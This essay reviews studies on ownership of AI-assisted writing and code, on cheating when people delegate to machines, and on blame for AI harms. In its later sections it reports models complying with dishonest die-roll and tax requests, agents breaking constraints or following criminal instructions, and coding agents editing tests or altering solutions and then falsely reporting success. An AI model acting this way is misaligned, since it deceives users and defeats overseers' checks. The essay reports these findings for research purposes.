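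In the first experiment, people found that writing a 150-word prompt was about as mentally demanding as writing the story themselves (3.90 and 4.10 out of 7) and took about as much effort (3.94 and 4.35). Neither difference was significant. But they rated their ownership 1.7 points lower when the AI turned their prompt into a story, which effort and thought can't easily explain. It probably matters to people that they chose the actual words, or that nobody else changed them.

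### Making short prompts a nuisance

In a follow-up study, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) let people write prompts of any length but made short ones laborious to submit. Users had to hold down the submit button in one version and repeatedly move a slider up and down in the other. Someone who typed 15 words had to hold the button for 54 seconds or move the slider 203 times, while someone who typed 150 words could submit them normally.

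They tested this on 29 people, then repeated the experiment with 30 others, who also saw AI suggestions whenever they stopped typing. The suggestions were questions about the story, such as how two characters had become friends. The figures below are medians.

| | Ordinary button | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length without suggestions (words) | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Ownership without suggestions (0 to 100) | 28.3 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
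| Prompt length with suggestions (words) | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |
| Ownership with suggestions (0 to 100) | 39.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 |

Both nuisances made people write more and feel more ownership. When the suggestions were added, people subjected to either nuisance wrote over 100 more words than people who saw no suggestions, but their ownership was not significantly higher. This counts against the idea that specifying more is enough to increase ownership. It isn't conclusive, because median ownership rose from 41 to 59 among people who held the button, and a real difference could easily go undetected with only about 30 such varied people in each group.

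Joshi and Vogel think that thought contributes most to people's sense of ownership. Ownership correlated more strongly with how mentally demanding people found the task (0.50 without suggestions and 0.62 with them) than with how much they wrote (0.28 and 0.37). But people rated ownership and mental effort in the same questionnaire, which can make the ratings look more closely related than they are. Everyone also used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the task.

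Effort alone may also make people feel that a result is their own. One participant said the slider created "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". If moving a slider can have this effect even though it decides nothing about the story, a company could increase its users' sense of ownership by giving them a pointless task.

### Who has the ideas, and when

Asking an AI to draft an essay from an outline is close to outcome-based interaction, because the writer decides what the essay should argue and leaves the sentences to the system. Gero, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Planning to Revision*, compared this kind of help with AI help in planning and revising. They had 253 people write short essays, some of them with one of these kinds of help.

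Any help reduced participants' sense of ownership. Help with planning reduced it only slightly, and help with drafting reduced it most. This is consistent with ownership depending on having the ideas, because a draft that the AI wrote from a participant's own outline contained significantly more of the AI's ideas than participants took from help with planning. One would expect help with planning to bring in the most outside ideas, but an outline evidently leaves a lot of thinking undone. Even if its writer believes she has settled the content, the AI still has to find the examples and the reasons.

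As the AI contributed more, the essays got better but people felt less ownership of them. The AI contributed both more text and more ideas, so the experiment doesn't show which of these reduced their sense of ownership.

The order of work may also affect whether people feel the result is theirs. *PeerPen* is a tool that helps people write replies in online mental health support groups. One user, who described the work as an even split, felt most ownership when writing a reply first and then having the AI strengthen it. Two others felt that they had only cleaned up the AI's text, and one of them would have preferred to write something for the AI to refine. *PeerPen* (2026) suggests that the order of contributions matters more than their proportions. A few remarks are weak evidence for this, but researchers could test it by keeping the amount of AI text constant and varying who writes first.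 If it is right, people will feel less ownership when they state a goal and correct the AI's text than when they write a draft for the AI to improve.

What people want to contribute also depends on the kind of writing. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) found that writers of mainly expository pieces regard ideas and planning as their main contribution, while those who care most about style and voice want more control over wording and revision. The short stories in Joshi and Vogel's study are probably closer to the second kind, so someone writing a business report may lose less of their sense of ownership than the study suggests.

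### Students and ChatGPT

People who come up with an idea and leave the execution to a machine should find it easier to regard the result as their own when it is a program, because few users care how a program's code reads. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave computing students half an hour to complete three introductory tasks in C. Of the 55 students they analysed, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off.

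The students with ChatGPT called 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% for the others. Both groups were asked how much of the code was theirs rather than from an AI or the internet, so a low answer may only describe where the code came from. But the students with ChatGPT also scored lower on a separate scale of felt ownership, averaging 2.92 out of 5 compared with 4.30.

Only two of the 29 students with AI claimed sole authorship, compared with half of those without it, and 11 would have named ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author. This willingness to credit the AI differs from the ghostwriter effect, perhaps because the questionnaire offered ChatGPT as a possible author and the students didn't have to sign a postcard.

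The average of 44.6% probably describes few of the students well. Fifteen of them pasted the instructions or starter code into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The first group was much closer to stating an outcome. The researchers had not planned to compare the two groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much ownership each group felt.

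Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on average, compared with 69% for those without it, and finished in about 16 minutes rather than 24. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the other group. The ChatGPT group may have felt less ownership because they wrote less, thought less or spent less time on the code, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

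### The engineer and the bricklayer

Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied much larger programs. In an elective course at a university in Latin America, 18 pairs of students had one week to build and publish an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. They had to use spec-driven development, in which the specification for each part comes before its code. The researchers analysed each project's recorded history and surveyed 33 of the 36 students.

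Agents wrote most of the specifications as well. Of the 277 specifications, 69% came from changes attributed to an agent, and students declared only three as handwritten. The rest had no declared origin, so the agents' actual share could be higher. Some students dictated a specification's sections in detail, while one just told the agent that it could write the spec.

Students typically credited themselves with half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code. Their answers to other questions showed a similar split:

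| Statement | Students who agreed |
|---|---|
| The code reflects my own ideas | 52% |
| I chose the main decisions in the code | 52% |
| I would put the project in my portfolio | 52% |
| I feel responsible for the code's defects | 52% |
| The specification is truly mine | 33% |
| The code is truly mine | 27% |

One student said, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer", and added that the result was not totally theirs. Others thought authorship belonged to whoever had the idea. Four students would put a project in their portfolio that they did not feel was theirs, which resembles the ghostwriter effect.

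The project records cast doubt on how far some of these students had really been the engineer. One claimed 70% of the ideas and none of the code, and had read none of it. Yet an agent had committed every specification in that project. The student who compared the agent to a bricklayer belonged to a team that had added about 57,000 lines of filler to reach the target and rewritten the project's history to backdate its specifications. Students may well have expressed some ideas only in conversation, and the record of those conversations was incomplete. But the specifications, where their ideas should have been easiest to find, are weak evidence that they made the decisions.

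Students who had read more of the agent's code reported more ownership of it (correlation 0.43). The typical student had read 30% of the code before accepting it. Ownership did not correlate significantly with the share of a team's changes that came from an agent (−0.18) or the share of its specifications that an agent wrote (−0.14).

Reading more code may not restore users' sense of ownership, because confident programmers may both read more code and feel more ownership of it. Confidence in one's own programming correlated with ownership even more strongly (0.57) than reading did. Pinto and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory and did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. All the significant correlations were also between two things that students reported about themselves, so the correlations may partly reflect students who gave favourable answers throughout.

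The lack of significant correlations with the record is weak evidence too. With 33 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest one. Both members of a pair also had the same team figures, and those figures varied little because nearly every team had delegated most of its code. Within pairs, feelings of ownership did seem to be related to the record. In 10 of the 14 pairs the researchers could compare, the student who had made more of the recorded changes felt more ownership, though that student did not report knowing the code significantly better.

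### Responsibility for something that isn't yours

*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people accept responsibility for AI-written code. Its 30 participants worked with coding assistants at three levels of autonomy. The assistants gave minimal help at the lowest level, made substantial suggestions at the middle level, and wrote complete code at the highest.

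Participants felt less that the code belonged to them with each increase in the AI's help. They identified with the code about as much at the middle level of help as at the low level, but much less when the AI wrote everything. They also felt less responsible for the code once the AI gave more than minimal help, but always felt some responsibility. At the highest level, they attributed both ownership and responsibility mainly to the AI.

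Participants became less comfortable claiming ownership of the code in front of technical reviewers, but they remained just as willing to explain how they had made it and to accept accountability for it in a working system. With 30 participants, the study could have missed a small decline in that willingness, but it would have to be much smaller than the decline in their sense of possession.

These results are consistent if accountability comes from a person's role. A developer can feel that a fault is mostly the AI's and still think it is her job to answer for it. The survey by Ververs and colleagues fits this explanation, since almost all the developers surveyed said that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes. So does *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), in which team members attributed ownership to whoever had defined the intent and guided the work, and consistently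 saw responsibility as a human duty.

People can accept responsibility for code and still hold the AI responsible too. In *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024), a survey of a company's employees, 89.2% said it was their responsibility to keep copyrighted material out of their code, and 96.2% said it was the assistant's, so most must have thought it was both. People who divide the code between themselves and an AI into shares that total 100% need not divide responsibility the same way.

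In the study by Pinto and colleagues, 17 students, just over half, felt responsible for defects, but only nine agreed that the code was truly theirs. At least eight therefore felt responsible for defects without agreeing that the code was their own. The same percentage that felt responsible also said that the code reflected their ideas, but these were not necessarily the same students, and having the ideas did not necessarily make them feel responsible.

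Owning the idea therefore isn't enough to make people regard the product as their own, and no study here shows that it makes them accept responsibility. Developers accept responsibility even for code they don't feel they own, probably because they think that's part of their job. This supports the view that users remain responsible, but not its defenders' reason, which is that users decide on the goal. It also doesn't show whether people without such a job would accept responsibility. The traveller has no professional duty to her colleague, and she may not feel that the cab booking was hers.

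It is also easy for people to say they accept accountability when nothing has gone wrong yet. Camargo asks whether people would attribute code in the same way after a successful delivery and after a failure, which these studies can't show. Some people also accept responsibility without being able to act on it. Six of the 17 students who felt responsible for their program's defects could not have modified its code without the agent.

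## Whether people ask for worse conduct when they only state a goal

A developer who says an agent wrote half her code has done nothing wrong, but a colleague who types "get my money back", half hoping the agent will tell the airline he was ill, is trying to benefit from a lie without telling it. If stating only a goal gives people moral distance from the lie, we would expect them to ask for more cheating that way than when they have to spell the lie out.

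Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ask for worse conduct when they only state a goal. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, they gave participants a chance to cheat for money and varied how the participants instructed a machine.

### Four ways to report a die roll

Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, so reporting a 6 paid six cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, the average for ten rolls of a fair die. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60. Researchers have used versions of this task in hundreds of studies, and cheating in it predicts real misconduct such as dodging fares on public transport.

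The first study assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. People in the first group reported the die rolls themselves. The second group wrote rules for what a machine should report for each number on the die, so someone who wanted to cheat had to enter something like "if the roll is 2, report 6". The third group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports: one accurate, one sometimes inflated and one always 6. The fourth group gave the machine a goal by setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five settings in between.

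| How people reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Choice of training data | Choosing the accurate examples | About 50% |
| Dial | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let those in the three machine groups choose to report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and they were roughly as dishonest as the people in the first study who had to use it. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would choose the machine when it offered training data or the dial than when it offered explicit rules, but the share was about the same for all three. So people apparently didn't seek out a vague way to cheat, though many cheated when they had one.

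The researchers also hadn't expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules. Vagueness can't explain that drop, because these participants spelled out every false report. Perhaps it is easier to cheat when something else makes the false report. Tontrup and Sprigman found something similar in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, where people divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35% chose to have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code, even though this made the experiment take much longer. Those who did gave significantly less than the others. Generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the difference doesn't come from selfish people choosing it. Based on a control condition in which an ordinary program did the same job, Tontrup and Sprigman attribute the effect to people seeing the AI as able to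 take some of the responsibility.

The 95% figure might have been lower if participants had rolled a die in private. They saw the rolls on the researchers' own web page, and Köbis and colleagues note that people are more honest in this version of the task. If more of the people reporting for themselves had cheated, the gap between them and the dial group would have been smaller.

### Six dishonest settings out of seven

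It was easy to count as dishonest with the dial because only the setting at the accurate end counted as honest. Moving it anywhere from one to five steps counted as partial cheating. Someone who set the dial at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven, or 86% of the time, which is about the share of participants who did. Choosing training data at random would have counted as dishonest only two times in three, while choosing rules at random would almost never have counted as honest.

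However, people weren't setting the dial at random. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible. If they had chosen at random, only a sixth would have done so.

Köbis and colleagues also repeated their analysis using the reported numbers instead of the three categories, and all the main findings held. This makes it unlikely that the dial result came mainly from people who moved it one step and gained a few cents. But the reanalysis doesn't address the dial's other peculiarity, that it offered a range of compromises. People writing rules could also compromise, for instance by turning every 1 into a 2, but they had to think of that themselves.

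In a further study, the researchers changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and found the same pattern, so people weren't avoiding the honest end because of the word "accuracy". But profit sounds like an ordinary goal in both pairs of labels, and neither pair mentions that the machine will lie to get it.

### Deniability or permission

Köbis and colleagues attribute their results to *plausible deniability*. People who want to profit from cheating also want to see themselves, and be seen, as honest. If the machine works out how to cheat, they can get the money without telling it to lie. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Rahwan compared telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and looking away.

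The results fit this explanation, and the researchers had predicted that the training data and the dial would produce more cheating. But they didn't measure deniability itself. They did ask participants about guilt, responsibility and other moral emotions, and found no clear interpretation of the answers.

Someone could deny having asked a machine to lie by saying either that she didn't know what it would do or that what she asked for wasn't cheating. The second defence might be sincere. If a paid experiment offers a setting called "maximize profit", a participant could reasonably conclude that the researchers don't mind if she uses it, and so not think she had asked for anything wrong.

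Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested both possibilities on 788 people in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. Everyone used the same seven-step dial, and possible payments ranged from 35 to 60 British pence. Half the participants could first try out the settings and see, for ten example rolls, what the machine would report and how much they would earn. Separately, half saw the dial labelled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

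Showing people what the machine would do made no significant difference to which setting they chose. Of those who saw the preview, 20% chose the honest setting and 27% chose the most dishonest one, compared with 22% and 24% of those who didn't. People did use the preview. Those who had it tried between seven and eight settings on average, compared with about three in the other group, and were better at predicting how much their chosen setting would earn.

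The labels mattered much more:

| | Accuracy to profit | Honesty to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the honest setting | 11% | 30% |
| Chose the most dishonest setting | 31% | 20% |
| Chose the midpoint | 20% | 20% |
| Average payment | 51p | 46p |

With the accuracy-to-profit dial, 11% of participants were honest, close to the original result of about 15%. The study used new participants, but it isn't an independent replication because the two teams overlap.

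These findings count against the first kind of deniability. If people had cheated because they could tell themselves they didn't know what the machine would do, seeing its false reports in advance should have stopped some of them. However, participants still underestimated what they would earn, even after seeing the preview, and most of all at the dishonest settings. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that participants may have guessed low to justify themselves or to keep some deniability. Only the most accurate tenth would get a bonus for their guesses.

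The effect of the labels is harder to interpret. With the honesty-to-cheating labels, participants said that choosing a high setting was less morally permissible and that they felt less honest. Reduced deniability could explain this, because the word "cheating" makes it harder for a participant to describe her choice innocently. But she can also infer from the word that the researchers consider the choice cheating, which would remove any impression that they had permitted it. Participants reported little guilt whichever labels they saw. They may have seen little wrong with taking the money, or they may have successfully excused themselves.

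The dial probably suggested to some people that profit was a legitimate aim. That can't be the whole explanation, because 70% of participants still moved away from the honest end when the other end was labeled "maximize cheating". By comparison, only about a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules in the original studies cheated. But those were different experiments, and a dial with that label also implies that the researchers expect some people to turn it.

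The practical lesson for designers is clearer than the psychological one. Supporters of the third view expected conduct to depend on what the interface shows people, and changing two labels nearly tripled the share who were fully honest. They would have been less likely to predict that an accurate preview would have no effect. If an agent showed the colleague a draft claim saying he had been ill, he might still send it. Asking him whether he wants to make a false claim might work better, if the result carries over from dials to conversations.

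### Requests in ordinary language

People rarely instruct AI agents with a dial. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. They also reported ten die rolls themselves. Participants then stated what they had meant the agent to report for each roll, and the researchers used these answers to classify the instructions.

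By this measure, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, about the same as with explicit rules and far below the roughly 85% of people who cheated with the dial. The comparison is between separate studies, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. Participants had also watched short videos of a machine following honest and dishonest instructions. Some of these instructions only hinted at what the writer wanted, so participants had seen how to be evasive, and most still asked for honest reports.

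Because people may have understated how much cheating they intended, GPT-4 and human raters also classified the same texts. GPT-4 judged 26% of them dishonest and the human raters 40%, mainly because the raters saw more requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have hinted at cheating they wouldn't admit to, as expected if they wanted deniability, or the raters may have read too much into clumsy instructions. Even 40% is less than half the rate of dishonesty among people who used the dial.

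In the die-roll study, people also didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans, under any of the three classifications. This suggests that people find human agents and chatbots about equally useful for cheating. It doesn't contradict Tontrup and Sprigman, who compared an AI with an ordinary program.

Stating a goal in words therefore doesn't have to affect what people ask for in the way the dial did. A text box allows vague requests but doesn't require them, and it doesn't present profit as a good thing to maximise. On the second view, people would ask for the same conduct whether they stated a goal or chose the steps, and the free-text result is closer to that prediction than to the first view's.

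It doesn't establish the second view's prediction, though, because writing in ordinary language isn't the same as stating only a goal. "Report exactly what you see" and "say 6 every time" are both rules, while "get me as much as you can" is a goal. Köbis and colleagues classified the texts by how much dishonesty they asked for, not by how much they left to the agent. People who wrote goals may therefore have asked for more cheating than people who wrote rules, with the average hiding the difference.

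### Cheating on a tax

Cheating on the die-roll task has no obvious victim except the researchers, who fund it. Köbis and colleagues also tested a more realistic temptation. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Someone who had earned $1 would keep 65 cents by declaring all of it and the whole dollar by declaring nothing. Participants again wrote instructions for a human and for a machine.

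Köbis and colleagues recruited 993 people and analysed 695, after removing 41 likely bots and 257 people whose instructions made no sense. Most of those 257 had misunderstood the task and asked the agent to do something like change the tax rate. The remaining participants wrote 1,390 instructions, and by their own account about 22% of these asked for some cheating, so the free-text result also held when the victim was a charity.

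This time, people intended human agents to declare slightly more of their income than machines, at 85.0% on average compared with 82.9%. The difference was statistically significant, but neither human raters nor AI models detected it in the texts. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would be a lot of money across a whole tax system. The effect is very weak, though, for one user deciding what to ask an agent.

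About 74% of participants in each of the two free-text studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had asked for cheating. This is surprising if people value agents as a way to cheat without doing it themselves. But the tasks took only a few minutes, and people might feel differently about a real tax return.

### Whether the agent goes along with it

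The researchers then gave the instructions to agents. Human agents earned five cents for every die roll they reported as the writer had intended, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives the results for people and for GPT-4 when the writer wanted full cheating:

| Task | Human agents who cheated fully | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
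| Tax | 26% | 61% |

In the tax results from Köbis and colleagues, human agents and the machine declared the full income equally often, in 35% of cases. But 39% of human agents compromised by declaring part of it, which the machine rarely did. Human agents were therefore less likely to carry out dishonest requests in full, though many still underreported the income.

Of three later models, only Llama 3.3 complied less often than GPT-4 in the die-roll task. It complied with 79% of requests for full cheating, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. The researchers also tested six kinds of warning, which varied in how specific they were and whether they appeared in the system's instructions or at the end of the user's. Any of the six made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three models became mostly honest only when the user's message ended by forbidding false reports "under any circumstances",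 a warning that a user who wants the agent to cheat is unlikely to add.

These models came out in 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are out of date. More recent tests have found large differences between models, but none repeated the die-roll task with requests written by people. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave 12 models performance targets that created an incentive to break ethical, legal or safety constraints. Violation rates ranged from zero to 62.8%, and most models broke constraints at least a quarter of the time. Some later judged their own actions unethical. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario involving fraud and violence. Twelve complied with criminal instructions in at least half the trials, while four, including GPT-5.2 and Claude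 Sonnet 4, resisted.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested newer models on coding tasks in which one of the supplied tests contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 changed correct solutions until the faulty test passed, then said that everything had passed. Qwen edited the test file in 18 attempts, although its instructions forbade this. In 264 cases of cheating by three models, the agent clearly explained the contradiction to the user only 27% of the time.

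Nobody in that study asked for cheating, so it doesn't show what a current model would do with a dishonest request. If the colleague's agent never lies to reach a goal, he would have to ask openly for a lie to get a dishonest refund. But if it lies without saying so, "get my money back" can get him one without his intending it. A user who knows which agents cheat can also request cheating just by choosing one of them. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

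### Isolating vagueness

Köbis has suggested limits on vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. These limits would make sense if vagueness itself leads people to ask for worse conduct, but the evidence doesn't yet establish that it does. The explicit rules and the dial also differed in how many dishonest options they offered, whether people had to write out false reports, what the labels implied about profit, and how well people could predict the outcome. Engelmann and colleagues kept the dial and changed its labels and predictability, but all their participants stated a goal, so they had no comparison group writing rules under the same conditions.

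Other research on ambiguity doesn't fill the gap. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) found that people cheated by larger amounts when the rules they had to follow were ambiguous and a machine verified their reports. The colleague's case is different because the ambiguity is in the instruction he gives.

To isolate the effect of vagueness, an experiment could offer everyone the same three results of 35, 48 or 60 cents. One group would choose between rules, such as "report every roll as 6", and the other between goals, such as "earn me 60 cents". Both would see the same preview of what the machine would report. Half of each group would also read beforehand that reporting anything except the actual roll is cheating. If people who chose goals still cheated more than people who chose rules after reading this, the difference couldn't be due to permission, the number of options or ignorance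 of what the machine would do. If the difference disappeared, the original dial probably increased cheating mainly by making profit look acceptable.

Researchers could make the same comparison in ordinary language by randomly assigning people to write either only the result they want or what the agent should report for each roll. They would then need to tell innocent vagueness from deliberate evasion, for example by paying the writers for correctly predicting what the agent will report. Someone who writes "do your best for me" and predicts ten sixes knew she was asking for cheating. If about 25% of the people writing rules asked for cheating, as in the existing studies, researchers would need roughly 330 people in each group to detect a rise to 35% among those writing goals.

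The task should also have an honest way to do better. In the die-roll game, nobody can honestly earn more than 35 cents, so "maximize profit" can hardly mean anything except lying. The colleague's request is more ambiguous, because an agent might get some of his money back by asking the airline for a goodwill payment. Ambiguity makes it easier for a dishonest user to deny asking for dishonesty, but it also means more of the people who type those words are honest. An experiment without an honest option can't show which effect is larger.

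## Whom people blame when the system chooses harmful means

When an agent hurts somebody, the first view predicts that other people will blame the user less if she stated only a goal than if she had chosen the means herself. The second view predicts that they will blame her about as much in either case.

### A request for money and a hacked bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a story much like Krook's pyramid scheme example. A user asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could assign more blame to one without assigning less to the other.

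In the first study, 50 people rated the AI's blame at 78.4 on average and Henry's at 45. The second study divided about 160 people among three versions of the story. In one, Henry told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at that bank. In another, he named only the goal, as before. In the last, he told the AI only about his political ambitions and need for funds, and the AI decided by itself to get rich.

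| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 47.4 | 86.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 73.7 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Participants blamed Henry far less when he had named only the goal than when he had named the hacking. They also thought he had been less able to foresee the outcome (42 out of 100, compared with 81). These results appear to match what the first view predicts.

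The last row shows that participants blamed Henry as much for confiding in the AI as for asking it for money. This is hard to reconcile with the view that users are responsible because they set the goal. With just over 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of about ten points, but there is no sign of one. Perhaps people partly blame whoever was using the AI, whatever he asked it to do.

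### What else changed in the story

Henry ordered a burglary in the story where he named the means and made an ordinary request in the one where he gave only a goal, so the stories differed in how wrong his conduct was as well as in how much he specified. The wording added to this difference by calling him "a malicious user" in the version with the explicit order and saying in the goal-only version that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". Participants may have blamed him for wanting to rob a bank and paid little attention to how detailed his instructions were.

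To separate the two, researchers would need a user who specifies an innocent method that causes harm. For example, one group could read that Henry told the AI to make money by reselling cheap phone chargers, which then started house fires. A second group would read that he asked only for money and that the AI chose the chargers. Both stories would include the same facts about what he could have known, and neither would describe him as malicious. If people blamed him more when he named the chargers, the choice of means would matter in itself. If they blamed him equally, the gap of 37 points in the bank story would mostly reflect the crime he asked for.

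The opposite case is missing too. Someone can state only a goal and still intend wrongdoing, like the colleague who types "get my money back" and hopes the agent will lie. Observers who know this might blame him nearly as much as if he had told the agent to lie.

Bank robbery is also an unusual way for an AI to carry out an ordinary request. But agents often break restrictions that users forgot to mention, and observers who know this may blame a user more for leaving them out. The result for a hacked bank therefore may not apply to a cab moved without the colleague's knowledge.

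### Swapping the roles

In their third study, Carro and Lagnado had the AI give the order and Henry do the hacking. They compared the ratings from 160 new participants with those from the second study.

| What the order said | Who gave it and who did the hacking | Blame for giving the order | Blame for the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking the bank | Human to AI | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Make money by hacking the bank | AI to human | 57.3 | 87.1 |
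| Make money | Human to AI | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Make money | AI to human | 25.9 | 93.9 |

When both parties knew about the crime, participants blamed the human more, whether he gave the order or carried it out. When the order mentioned only money, they blamed whoever decided to hack the bank, though they blamed a human more than an AI for that decision (93.9 compared with 73.7). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse an order or think of an alternative.

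The study has no version in which one person asks another for money and the second person robs the bank, so we can't tell whether people blame a user more or less for giving the job to an AI than for giving it to an employee. Henry was blamed more (49.7) than an AI that made the same request (25.9), but that may be because he is human or because his request went to a machine.

### Who else is in the story

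A fourth study, with 159 people in the analysis, added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry stated only a goal, the company had skipped security tests that could have predicted the failure. Henry had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, and the company said it expected users to supervise the system continuously.

Participants rated the developer's blame at about 82, the AI's at 68.5 and Henry's at 36.4. Henry's rating was significantly lower than in the second study, even though he had now failed to supervise the system. Those who argue that users remain responsible expected people to blame a user more for skipping an easy check. But watching an agent all afternoon may not count as easy, and the developer's own negligence probably drew attention away from Henry's. Telling users to supervise the system did little to protect the developer from blame.

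In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered before release that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants still blamed Henry most, at 87.5, compared with 77.8 for the developer and 49.2 for the AI, so the developer's carelessness did little to excuse him.

In the fifth study, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Henry made the same request for money as before, but his blame averaged only 28.2, compared with 79.3 for the tool and 69.9 for the model. His conduct doesn't explain why describing the AI in more detail should make him less blameworthy. Carro and Lagnado think people spread responsibility over the parties they read about, even when they rate each party on a separate scale.

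The scores for a user who states only a goal thus ranged from 28 to 50 depending on the rest of the story, so neither figure is a general measure of how much people blame such users. Carro and Lagnado also take their results as evidence against the responsibility gap, since people kept blaming humans. But Matthias was arguing about who can justly be held responsible, and people can blame somebody who doesn't deserve it.

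### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to show the opposite. In four experiments, people read about a two-member team that processes loans at a bank. An audit finds the team responsible for an error but doesn't say which member made it. Half the participants read that the teammate was an AI system and half a human colleague. They then used one or more sliders to divide responsibility between the two, so any points given to one came off the other.

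The figures show the points out of 100 that participants gave to the human whose teammate varied.

| Study and error | People | Whom they judged | Human teammate | AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | 302 | Themselves | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2: falsified financial information | 602, shared with the next row | An employee | 51.4 | About 65 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | As above | An employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
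| 3: loans that clients couldn't repay | 296 | Themselves | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | 601, shared with the next row | An employee called Jo | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | As above | Themselves | 45.3 | 55.6 |

People assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even when they were that human. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference. In the first study, however, people with an AI teammate took slightly less than half the responsibility.

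Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they didn't publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. The first result was only moderately convincing (p = .036), but the effect was much clearer in the other three studies, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. It could still be specific to bank loans. In three of the four studies, the researchers also averaged answers about whom the outcome depended on, who was most responsible and who should take most of the punishment, so we can't tell which of these the AI changed.

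The proposed explanation is perceived autonomy. An AI seems to work within limits that others have set, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned its work or overruled it. In the second study, participants thought the human had more freedom than an AI teammate to plan the work and make decisions alone. This perception statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that an AI teammate added to the human's share. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, and some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify the responsibility they had assigned. A proper test would have to vary how much freedom the AI has.

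Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI did not significantly threaten participants' sense of their own worth. Participants thought an AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this didn't explain how they divided responsibility.

People can still put some of the blame on a system with little freedom. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found that people divided responsibility for a car accident between the driver and the warning system when the system was AI-powered, but not when it was mechanical, even though they regarded both systems as mere tools. So people may not hold a user fully responsible for what an agent does, even if they see the agent as a tool.

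### Whether the findings conflict

Carro and Lagnado compared a user with his AI, and compared users who gave different instructions. Nyilasy and colleagues instead compared a person who had an AI teammate with a person who had a human one. It could easily be true both that people blame an AI more than its user when they know the AI chose the crime, and that they expect more of a person whose teammate is an AI.

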